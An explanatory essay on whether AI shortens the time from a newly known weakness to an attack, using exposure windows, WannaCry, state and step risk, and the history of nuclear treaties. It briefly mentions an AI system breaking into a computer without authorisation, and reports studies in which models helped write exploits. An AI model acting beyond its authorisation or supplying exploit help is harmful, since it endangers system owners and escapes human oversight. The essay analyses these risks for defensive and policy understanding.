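# Whether AI-assisted misuse could shorten the time from a new threat to an attack, and why the speed of technological change worries safety researchers

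## What are the stages between a new threat and an attack?

AI-assisted misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a language model write his emails, or a hacker might have a model search a program for flaws. When a new weakness comes to light, attackers need time to act on it and everyone else needs time to prepare. This timing particularly worries some AI safety researchers, who argue that AI shortens the attackers' preparations while patches, safeguards, norms and treaties still take months, years or decades.

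The argument about timing concerns misuse, in which a person wants an attack and AI may let them carry it out sooner. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish misuse from accidents, in which someone uses a system in a way that risks harm nobody wanted. They add that when people lose control of an AI system, there need not be a "user" at all. An AI system that breaks into a computer without anyone's authorisation therefore raises a separate problem of control.

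### From discovery to harm

A threat goes through roughly five stages. First, someone discovers a weakness or a dangerous capability. Knowledge of it, or access to it, then spreads. Someone turns it into a working weapon, someone uses the weapon against a target, and the attack causes harm.

In software, the weakness is a flaw in a program and the weapon is an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to make a computer do what its owner does not want. A *zero-day* is a flaw that someone finds or exploits before the program's maker has a fix. An *N-day* is a flaw that is already public or has a fix, but remains on some machines. The fix is called a patch, and the *patch gap* is the time between when a patch is published and when it is installed on a given system.

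N-days, which are flaws that already have a patch, are still dangerous because the patch also guides attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how attackers compare the program before and after the update to find what changed, then work back to the flaw. As soon as a patch is published, attackers can start studying it while users are still installing it.

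A dangerous capability in an AI model goes through the same stages in a different way. It tends to appear first in a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models at a given date. The developer can choose to offer that model only through a service that blocks harmful requests. Later the capability may appear in cheaper models, or in an *open-weight model*, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Safeguards are less effective then because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, small teams with access to the weights can remove some of them cheaply. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its arrival in models that many more people can use. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" because society can use it to prepare defences.

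Harm also occurs in stages. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, a criminal uses AI-written deceptive emails to break into an arms manufacturer's computers. The break-in is the initial harm, and the larger impact comes later if the criminal sells the stolen documents to a state that uses them to copy a weapon. A defender who missed the emails may still have time to limit the later harm.

### Knowledge, money, materials and access

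AI can speed up only some of these stages. *Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance on a task from using an AI system, and its size depends on what was limiting the person.

Discovery and weapon-making in software depend mostly on knowledge. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that finding a zero-day can take months of expert research, which has kept sophisticated attacks largely in the hands of well-resourced groups. Money mattered because it paid for experts, so if a model can do part of their work, the same money can pay for much more research.

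Deployment takes more than knowledge, because an attacker has to find machines with the flaw, get the exploit onto them, avoid detection, and run the servers that control the operation. Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard division of a cyberattack into seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and finally carrying out the attacker's goal. They then look for bottlenecks, the steps that take attackers the most time, effort and skill, because making those steps easier helps attackers most. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which covered every step, from researching published flaws to picking out sensitive documents among stolen files.

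The same paper distinguishes capability uplift, which lets someone carry out an attack that was previously beyond them, from throughput uplift, which lets someone already capable attack faster or hit more targets. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI was mainly adding speed and scale. They had tested only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their judgement is now dated. Xiao and colleagues report that a 2026 model wrote working exploits within hours in their tests.

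Getting materials is a different kind of obstacle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes what success nuclear controls have had partly to a physical bottleneck, the need for enriched uranium. Someone who learns about enrichment from a language model still has to obtain the uranium. A biological attack also requires materials and laboratory work, so the evidence from software does not automatically apply to it.

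Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to choose targets, 40 days to write an exploit and 10 days to deliver it, one after the other. If AI cuts the writing to an hour, the attack takes about 20 days instead of 60. Targeting and delivery are then the bottleneck, so writing exploits even faster would save almost no time. The remaining 20 days shrink only if AI also helps with targeting or delivery.

### Attack time, response time and exposure

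*Attack time* is the time from the moment a weakness or dangerous capability becomes known to its first use in a real attack. *Response time* is the time from the same moment until patches, safeguards or rules protect most of those exposed. The danger lies in the difference between them:

exposure = max(0, response time − attack time)

If the first attack comes on day 20 and protection on day 50, the exposure is 30 days. If protection comes before the attack, the exposure is zero. With a zero-day, the attack may come before the public knows of the flaw. The attack time is then negative, and the exposure is longer than the response time.

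The idea is old in security. Winn Schwartau puts it as P > D + R, meaning a barrier is good enough if it protects (P) for longer than detection (D) and reaction (R) take together. In his example of a jewellery shop, detection and reaction take 121 seconds. If the window gives no protection, the robbers have about two minutes uninterrupted.

In his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Bruce Schneier (2000) described a software flaw's "window of exposure," which stays open until the user installs the patch. He measured its size as an area under a curve, because the danger depends on both how long the window stays open and how many people can exploit the flaw. He wrote that the number of people grows quickly once someone publishes a tool that automates the attack. The formula above leaves out this number. AI could increase the danger without shortening the time to an attack, by letting more people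 attack during the same 30 days.

Both quantities are harder to measure than to define, and for attack time the difficulty is secrecy. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, guidance from a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists the events that outsiders can usually see, including the publication of an exploit and the observation of attacks. The list does not include the moment when a working exploit first exists. Attackers have good reason to hide that moment, and defenders generally infer it later from an attack or a published exploit. The first *known* attack may also come after the actual first attack, so measured attack times will tend to be too long.

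Response time varies between organisations. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* gives each organisation that runs the software its own record of whether it has deployed the fix. When the software's maker also runs it as an online service, the maker can install the fix, perhaps before the public has heard of the flaw. When customers run their own copies, some install the fix within days, some take months, and some never do. Schneier mentions a series of credit card thefts in early 2000 that exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch a year and a half earlier. An average response time would hide the machines that are patched late or never, which are the ones attackers look for.

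### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. On 12 May, 59 days later, a program called WannaCry began using the flaw to spread between computers, locking each one and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the attack's effect on England's National Health Service, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

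The attack time was 59 days, counted from the release of the patch. A hospital computer patched on day 20 had an exposure of max(0, 20 − 59) = 0 days, so WannaCry could not infect it through this flaw. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install the patch. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running Windows systems that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support.

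Response times also varied widely within the NHS. By the evening of 14 May, 61 days after Microsoft released the patch and two days into the emergency, 44% of general practitioners' surgeries had applied the necessary patches. About 5% of the NHS's equipment still ran Windows XP, including some medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, that hospitals could not update themselves. Microsoft had stopped issuing patches for XP, so these machines had no patch available until Microsoft released one immediately after the attack.

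Exposure did not always lead to harm. WannaCry infected 595 surgeries, a small share of the nearly 8,000 implied by the 44% figure. On the first evening, a researcher found and triggered a "kill-switch" that stopped it from locking more machines. According to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out even without the patch. However, 46 of the 80 hospital and other NHS trusts that were disrupted had no reported infection. Some had shut down their own systems as a precaution, and others depended on data from an infected neighbour.

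The National Security Agency of the United States built the exploit that WannaCry used, known as EternalBlue, before the patch existed, so the 59 days do not measure how long it took to write an exploit from the patch. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue about a month before the attack, which gave WannaCry's makers a finished tool to adapt. Faster exploit writing would have mattered if there had been no leak and the attackers had needed to work from the patch alone.

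If the gap had been one day instead of 59, the attack would have arrived on 15 March, two days before NHS Digital's first alert. No one can calculate how many more NHS machines it would have reached, because the Department of Health had no formal way of checking who had followed the alerts. A hypothetical fleet of 100 computers shows the pattern.

| Computers | Day of patching | Exposure if the attack comes on day 59 | Exposure if the attack comes on day 1 |
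|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 0 days | 6 days |
| 30 | 30 | 0 days | 29 days |
| 15 | 90 | 31 days | 89 days |
| 5 | Never | No end | No end |

On day 59, 20 computers are still vulnerable to an attack, compared with all 100 on day 1. The five that nobody ever patches are vulnerable on both days. An attack on day 1 mostly affects the 80 whose owners patched within a month, because they were safe only when attackers took longer than that.

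Good patching practice today would not close a gap of that kind. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service as an example of fairly quick patch management. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. This process would be finished long before an attack on day 59 but would have barely begun if the attack came on day 1.

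Speed alone gives attackers a limited advantage. Cutting attack time from 59 days to one adds up to 58 days of exposure for each computer, while cutting it from one day to one hour adds less than a day. When attacks come that quickly, exposure is almost the same as the defender's response time. The defender can reduce it by patching faster, or by relying on protection that was in place before anyone knew of the flaw, such as a firewall.

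## Why might fast change be dangerous in itself?

Exposure grows when attackers speed up and defenders do not. Some researchers think that technology in general creates this kind of gap. It speeds up, they argue, while the people and institutions that have to manage it do not. In outline, the argument goes:

1. Technology develops faster and faster, and AI may speed it up further by doing research.
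2. Human deliberation, institutions, and learning by trial and error do not speed up equally.
3. Some mistakes are permanent.
4. Faster change therefore leads to worse decisions at higher stakes.

Misuse is one case of this, in which attackers are the side that speeds up. The "higher stakes" also depend on some of the new technologies being more destructive than the old ones, since rapid improvement in something like kitchen appliances would not be dangerous.

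### Slow laws and entrenched technologies

The "pacing problem" is the tendency of technology to develop faster than the laws and norms that govern it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technologies are emerging ever faster while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because of gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. As a result, regulators apply outdated rules to some problems, while others have no meaningful oversight.

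Part of the gap between technology and law has little to do with how fast technology moves. The policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) lists dysfunctional government among the causes, along with citizens who quickly get used to new tools and expect more of them. A legislature too divided to pass a law would lag behind even a slow technology. The pacing problem is therefore good evidence that institutions are slow, but weaker evidence that slowing technology would close the gap.

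A slow response matters more if the chance to respond runs out. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control" in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because young technologies are still changing and their effects only become visible after wide deployment.

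The dilemma exists at any speed, but fast change makes it worse if technologies become entrenched sooner and their harms do not become clear sooner. Suppose a technology takes 12 years to become entrenched and its harms take eight years to become clear. Regulators then have four years to act on what they know while the technology is still easy to change. If it becomes entrenched in three years and the harms still take eight, regulators learn of the problem five years after entrenchment. In practice, some harms would show up earlier because more people would be using the technology, so the window would not always shrink this much. The problem is worst for harms that take years to develop however many users there are.

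An open-weight AI model is an extreme example of entrenchment. Its developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so the release is permanent from the first day.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or correct later, rather than slowing technology down or trying to predict its effects better. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage closely with his work. Reversible decisions would weaken the argument that fast change is dangerous in itself, even if technology changed just as fast. For example, a developer that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw it after discovering a danger, so a hasty release does less lasting damage.

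### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most detailed recent version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think advanced AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, as computing power increases and models become cheaper to run. Once AI systems can collectively do almost all of the thinking that research requires, which they expect within two decades, total research effort would grow at a rate much closer to AI's. In their model, making a century of progress in a decade requires very roughly 1,000 times as much research effort, which they raise to 10,000 times to allow for physical experiments and laboratory equipment. Even in their conservative scenario,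 effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

The weakest point of this forecast is probably the assumption that more thinking will lead to more technology. Adding AI researchers would not make a clinical trial run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up much more than drug development or particle physics. If they are right, software would change faster than anything that requires a laboratory.

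"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates very fast change by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed history, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Around 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year on average. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who argued against firing a nuclear torpedo during the crisis, has less than an hour to persuade his captain.

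Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." The imagined crisis lasts only seven hours longer. But his remark is one participant's guess about something that did not happen, and it doesn't show how much worse decisions become with each day lost.

The danger comes from asymmetric acceleration, where technology speeds up and human thought does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the thought experiment, taken literally, would be harmless, because if every historical process ran ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner. President Kennedy would also think ten times faster, so he could do 200 minutes of thinking in his 20 minutes. In their second version of the experiment, technology advances at its actual historical pace, but everyone is awake for only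 one hour and 40 minutes a day. People have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development, and they are under more pressure to act quickly.

The same distinction applies to exposure. Take the earlier example of a first attack on day 20 and protection on day 50.

| What speeds up | First attack | Protection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 20 | Day 50 | 30 days |
| Attackers and defenders, tenfold | Day 2 | Day 5 | 3 days |
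| Attackers only, tenfold | Day 2 | Day 50 | 48 days |

If everything ran ten times faster, new flaws would also appear ten times as often, so computers would spend the same share of their time exposed as before. The middle row is therefore not an improvement, and the situation gets worse only in the last row.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast progress would pose distinctive problems, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, and that people should start preparing now. They do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall.

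### Could AI advisers help institutions keep up?

If AI can speed up research, it might also speed up government. An AI adviser could read all the evidence on a new threat in minutes, draft a rule and forecast its effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such advisers might help significantly. Taken further, this is an argument against preparing for most problems, since a sufficiently capable and trustworthy AI could deal with them when they arise.

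MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, in part, that some problems will arise before AI is good enough to help with them. A system might help someone build a weapon before any system can competently organise the defence. Some delays also aren't caused by a lack of analysis. Political terms last years, replacing a leader can take months or longer, and treaties can take years to negotiate. They doubt that even superintelligent AI would necessarily speed these processes up dramatically.

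Officials might also fail to use AI that could help them. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, civil servants working in sensitive areas in the United States or Britain could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Politicians already pick human advisers partly for loyalty and ideology, and they could ignore an AI whose advice they dislike.

Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. A government can rewrite its procurement rules, which would answer part of the argument. The time that dozens of states need to agree to a treaty, or that the public needs to object to a bad law, is harder to shorten because some of that delay is deliberate. An attacker does not need anyone's agreement, so AI advice will tend to save more time for a single person with a plan than for a body that has to win consent.

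Institutions could also keep pace with technology by leaving people out of decisions, but they would lose the judgement that human oversight provides. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that states racing to develop AI may drop this oversight because it slows research to human speed.

### State risks and step risks

A different objection is that fast progress brings defences sooner as well as weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this too. In biology, their examples include ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems for tracking new pathogens. They still expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. But a higher yearly risk does not show that fast change is more dangerous overall, because the total risk can still be lower if there are fewer dangerous years.

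In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and it does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

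AI-assisted misuse involves both state risks, which grow the longer a dangerous situation lasts, and step risks, which come from a single change. A city with no protection against an engineered virus faces a state risk, because each extra year gives someone another chance to attack it. Releasing a model that can design such a virus would create a step risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model the effect of speed on state risk. They consider only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in a year, depends only on the level of technology. The probability that civilisation survives is

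S = e^(−X)

where X is the cumulative risk, or the hazard added up over all future time. Each level of technology contributes its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there. If the hazard at some level is 1% a year and society stays for ten years, that level adds 0.10 to X. If society passes through in five years, it adds 0.05. Faster progress might look alarming to the people living through it, since the hazard may rise sooner, but X falls.

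In this model, if technology stops advancing at a level with any hazard at all, X grows forever and a catastrophe eventually happens. The same happens at any speed of progress if the hazard never falls towards zero as technology advances. Faster progress therefore either helps or makes no difference.

Survival therefore depends on the hazard eventually falling, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could make it fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. In *Existential risk and growth*, an earlier version of the work, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", with the technology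 to destroy itself but not yet the wealth to make itself safe.

The result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, two economists who generally favour faster growth, give an example of asymmetric acceleration, in which this condition fails. They set the hazard at time t equal to A × x. Technology, A, raises the hazard. The other factor, x, represents safety policies and tools that improve on their own timetable, and it shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the probability of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that backing vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up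 or slowing down all research.

The planner assumption is another weakness. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with competing AI firms. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. The planner assumption fits misuse even less well, because a terrorist does not weigh humanity's consumption against its survival. Wealth might still pay for better defences, but it would not make every attacker more cautious.

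Speed has no such clear benefit for step risks. Suppose the future holds a fixed series of dangerous experiments, each with its own chance of disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that running them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. But in a later version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that faster growth raises the risk of transition if the hazard is "strictly convex" in the rate of experimentation, meaning that ten experiments in a year are more than twice as dangerous as five. If institutions do not speed up, there is reason to expect this, because the same regulators would have to watch twice as many experiments at once.

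The abstract of the December 2025 version still concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a reason not to stop technological development altogether, but a particular acceleration, such as one driven by AI, might still exceed the safest rate.

### When the two kinds of risk disagree

An invented example shows how speed can lower one kind of risk and raise the other. A society is vulnerable to engineered viruses until it has much better vaccines and air filtration, which will take 50 years of research at the normal pace. Until then, this vulnerability adds 0.01 a year to the cumulative hazard. Scientists also develop five risky new techniques, one every ten years. With ten years to prepare, each technique adds another 0.02. At double the pace, the research takes 25 years, but people have only five years to prepare for each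 technique, so each one adds 0.06.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the standard formula, 1 − e^(−H), for turning a cumulative hazard H into a probability of catastrophe.

| Source of risk | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Years of vulnerability (state) | 50 × 0.01 = 0.50, or 39% | 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, or 22% |
| New techniques (step) | 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, or 10% | 5 × 0.06 = 0.30, or 26% |
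| Both | 0.60, or 45% | 0.55, or 42% |

Doubling the pace reduces the risk from years of vulnerability but increases the risk from new techniques, and the combined risk is slightly lower at the double pace. If the yearly hazard were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the totals would be 0.35 at the normal pace and 0.425 at the double pace, or 30% and 35%, so the normal pace would be safer. The two paces are equally safe at a yearly hazard of 0.008, where the 25 years saved reduce the total by the same 0.20 that hurrying adds.

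The case against speed depends heavily on the assumption that less preparation makes each technique more dangerous. If each technique added 0.02 at either pace, doubling the pace would add no danger and would still remove 25 years of vulnerability. The case therefore requires both that new technologies are dangerous and that people are less prepared for them when they arrive sooner.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real technologies, and even the choice of what to include as a state risk can change the answer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the step to AI, which was a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the point of view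 of people alive today. Most of them will die of age or disease if medicine does not improve, so waiting is itself very dangerous for them. He compares developing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A calculation that also counted future generations could easily favor delay, since extinction would prevent them from ever living and waiting would not harm them.

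Bostrom's paper also suggests that the pace can vary. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy under many assumptions is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. In the example, society would hurry through the vulnerable years and then take its time over each dangerous technique. For misuse, this works only if nobody else gets the capability during the pause, since a leak or a rival's release would end it early.

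A pause is also wasted if people do not use it to prepare. Gan models an AI developer that divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. The catastrophe in this model is a loss of human control, but the same reasoning applies to preparing for misuse. In Gan's main scenario, which rests on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, putting all computing power into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. If the research were half as productive, each halving would take twice as long. If it achieved nothing, waiting would only add months of state risk.

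## How long did nuclear safeguards and treaties take, and is the comparison fair?

Models such as Gan's have to make assumptions about how well people will use any extra time. Nuclear weapons are a real case. They arrived suddenly, governments saw the danger at once, and historians have studied what those governments did in the following years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States first used one, while the main rules on nuclear weapons took about two decades to establish.

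### The record from 1938 to 1972

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. Less than seven years later, in August 1945, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| Year | Years from 1945 | Weapons and crises | Safeguards and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | −7 | Discovery of fission | |
| 1945 | 0 | First test and first use | |
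| 1946 | 1 | | Baruch Plan fails |
| 1949 | 4 | First Soviet test | |
| 1952 | 7 | First British test, first American hydrogen bomb | |
| 1957 | 12 | | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| 1960 | 15 | First French test | |
| Early 1960s | About 17 | | Electronic locks on American weapons |
| 1962 | 17 | Cuban Missile Crisis | |
| 1963 | 18 | | Hotline, Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1964 | 19 | First Chinese test | |
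| 1968 | 23 | | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) signed |
| 1970 | 25 | | NPT in force |
| 1972 | 27 | | SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty |

The number of atomic bombs also grew at least 500-fold between 1947 and 1959, before any treaty limited it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that there were fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

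If the capability is counted as known from the discovery of fission, the attack time was seven years. The response time depends on which safeguard counts as protection. It was 25 years for the test ban, which gives an exposure of 18 years, and 32 years for the NPT's entry into force, which gives an exposure of 25. Someone who thinks no treaty protects most people from a nuclear war would say the exposure has not ended.

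The seven years do not measure how quickly the capability spread, because the country that invented the bomb was also the first to use it. The four years from Hiroshima to the first Soviet test, in August 1949, come closer to measuring that, and the test surprised most American planners. In September 1944, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised that other countries could catch up within four years, but one early American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly.

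Information also got out, some of it with Groves's approval. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the project, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked and how scientists had developed it. Groves supported publication to justify the project's large cost and to set limits on what could be made public. He also wrongly believed it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

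### The Baruch Plan

Governments quickly sought a solution. In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. By March, a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had a detailed plan, which a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted.

Oppenheimer's group thought inspections alone could not keep countries from making bombs. They proposed a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's supply of uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use. Countries could still build power stations. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end of a series of stages. According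 to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no Security Council veto could block. He also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead," as Williams (2005) recounts.

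Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

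The two sides argued largely about who would take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and facilities while the United States still had its bombs. If the Americans then walked away, they would have lost little and gained a list of targets. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before it had any good way of knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building some. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, because Moscow would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington as a mortal threat.

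Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted the United States to keep its bombs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result.

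This list does not include a shortage of time. The plan was ready ten months after Hiroshima, and the commission voted on it six months later. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes the Soviet test of 1949 as effectively ending the chance for a central atomic authority, which implies that the chance lasted about four years. On Zaidi and Dafoe's account, there was little chance to begin with, and a slower Soviet bomb programme would have extended a negotiation that neither side expected to succeed.

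### How the nuclear taboo formed

After the Baruch Plan failed, no rule prevented anyone from using nuclear weapons, and few people outside pacifist, church and scientific circles thought it wrong. Shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how this attitude gave way to a "nuclear taboo", a widespread belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons first.

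Two precedents in 1945 suggested how people might come to see the atomic bomb. Air forces had spent the war bombing cities, and the American air force regarded the bomb as a more powerful way of doing the same. But armies had not used poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, after using it heavily in the First. Truman's early decisions made it more likely that people would come to see the bomb as they saw gas. He gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency rather than the military, and allowed only the president to order their use. In 1948 a UN commission put atomic bombs in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", alongside chemical and biological weapons.

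President Eisenhower's administration tried to reverse this. In October 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that they had to find a way to "remove the taboo". The same month, a new policy directed the armed forces to treat nuclear weapons as no less available for use than other munitions. Dulles argued publicly for several years that small nuclear weapons were like conventional ones.

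Dulles lost the argument, partly because of the weapons tests. Hydrogen bomb tests from 1954 on spread radioactive fallout around the world, and a protest movement grew in North America, western Europe and Japan. By the mid-1950s, polls showed that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first. In May 1957 he conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept their general use in local conflicts.

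Tannenwald gives four main causes for the nuclear taboo's success. The protest movement and non-nuclear states campaigned for it. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack strengthened the habit of not using the weapons. A complete ban fit the fear of escalation better than a rule allowing small nuclear attacks. The weapons also spread slowly to other countries, which "created time for the taboo to take root." She adds that chance played a part, since the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

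The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that morality mattered this much. He prefers to speak of a "tradition of nonuse" that leaders kept up mostly out of prudence, including worry about setting a precedent. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a later review of the debate, describes how researchers have since tried to separate the two explanations with survey experiments, war games and virtual-reality crises. Dulles's complaints are good evidence for Tannenwald's side, because he wanted to use the weapons more freely and blamed public opinion for stopping him. But they don't show that public opinion would have been enough without the fear of Soviet retaliation.

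### Why the treaties came when they did

The later safeguards asked much less of governments than the Baruch Plan had. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects civilian plants to check that nobody is diverting material into weapons. It does not own the world's uranium and cannot take away a country's bombs. Three countries already had bombs when it was founded, so it could only try to limit further spread. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes critics' argument that the agency has sometimes done the opposite, because sharing peaceful nuclear technology has helped some states to build weapons they would not otherwise have built.

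Electronic locks, known as permissive action links, prevent anyone from activating a nuclear weapon without the right code. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, trace their invention to fears of an accidental or unauthorised launch. These fears became more pressing after the United States sent many small nuclear weapons to Europe in the 1950s, because many more people then handled them. The locks did not need a treaty, because the American government could fit them to its own weapons. It later shared the technology with the Soviet Union, which made both countries safer.

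The hotline was a response to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American intelligence estimated at the time that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. Eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

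The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Concern about radioactive fallout contributed as much to the treaty as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Public pressure had already led the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to suspend testing in 1958, but the suspension did not last. The treaty reduced fallout without limiting how many bombs anyone could build.

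The NPT let five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while everyone else promised not to acquire them. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the two superpowers had come to see further spread as a threat to them both. They found this easier to agree on than disarmament because the treaty left their own arsenals alone.

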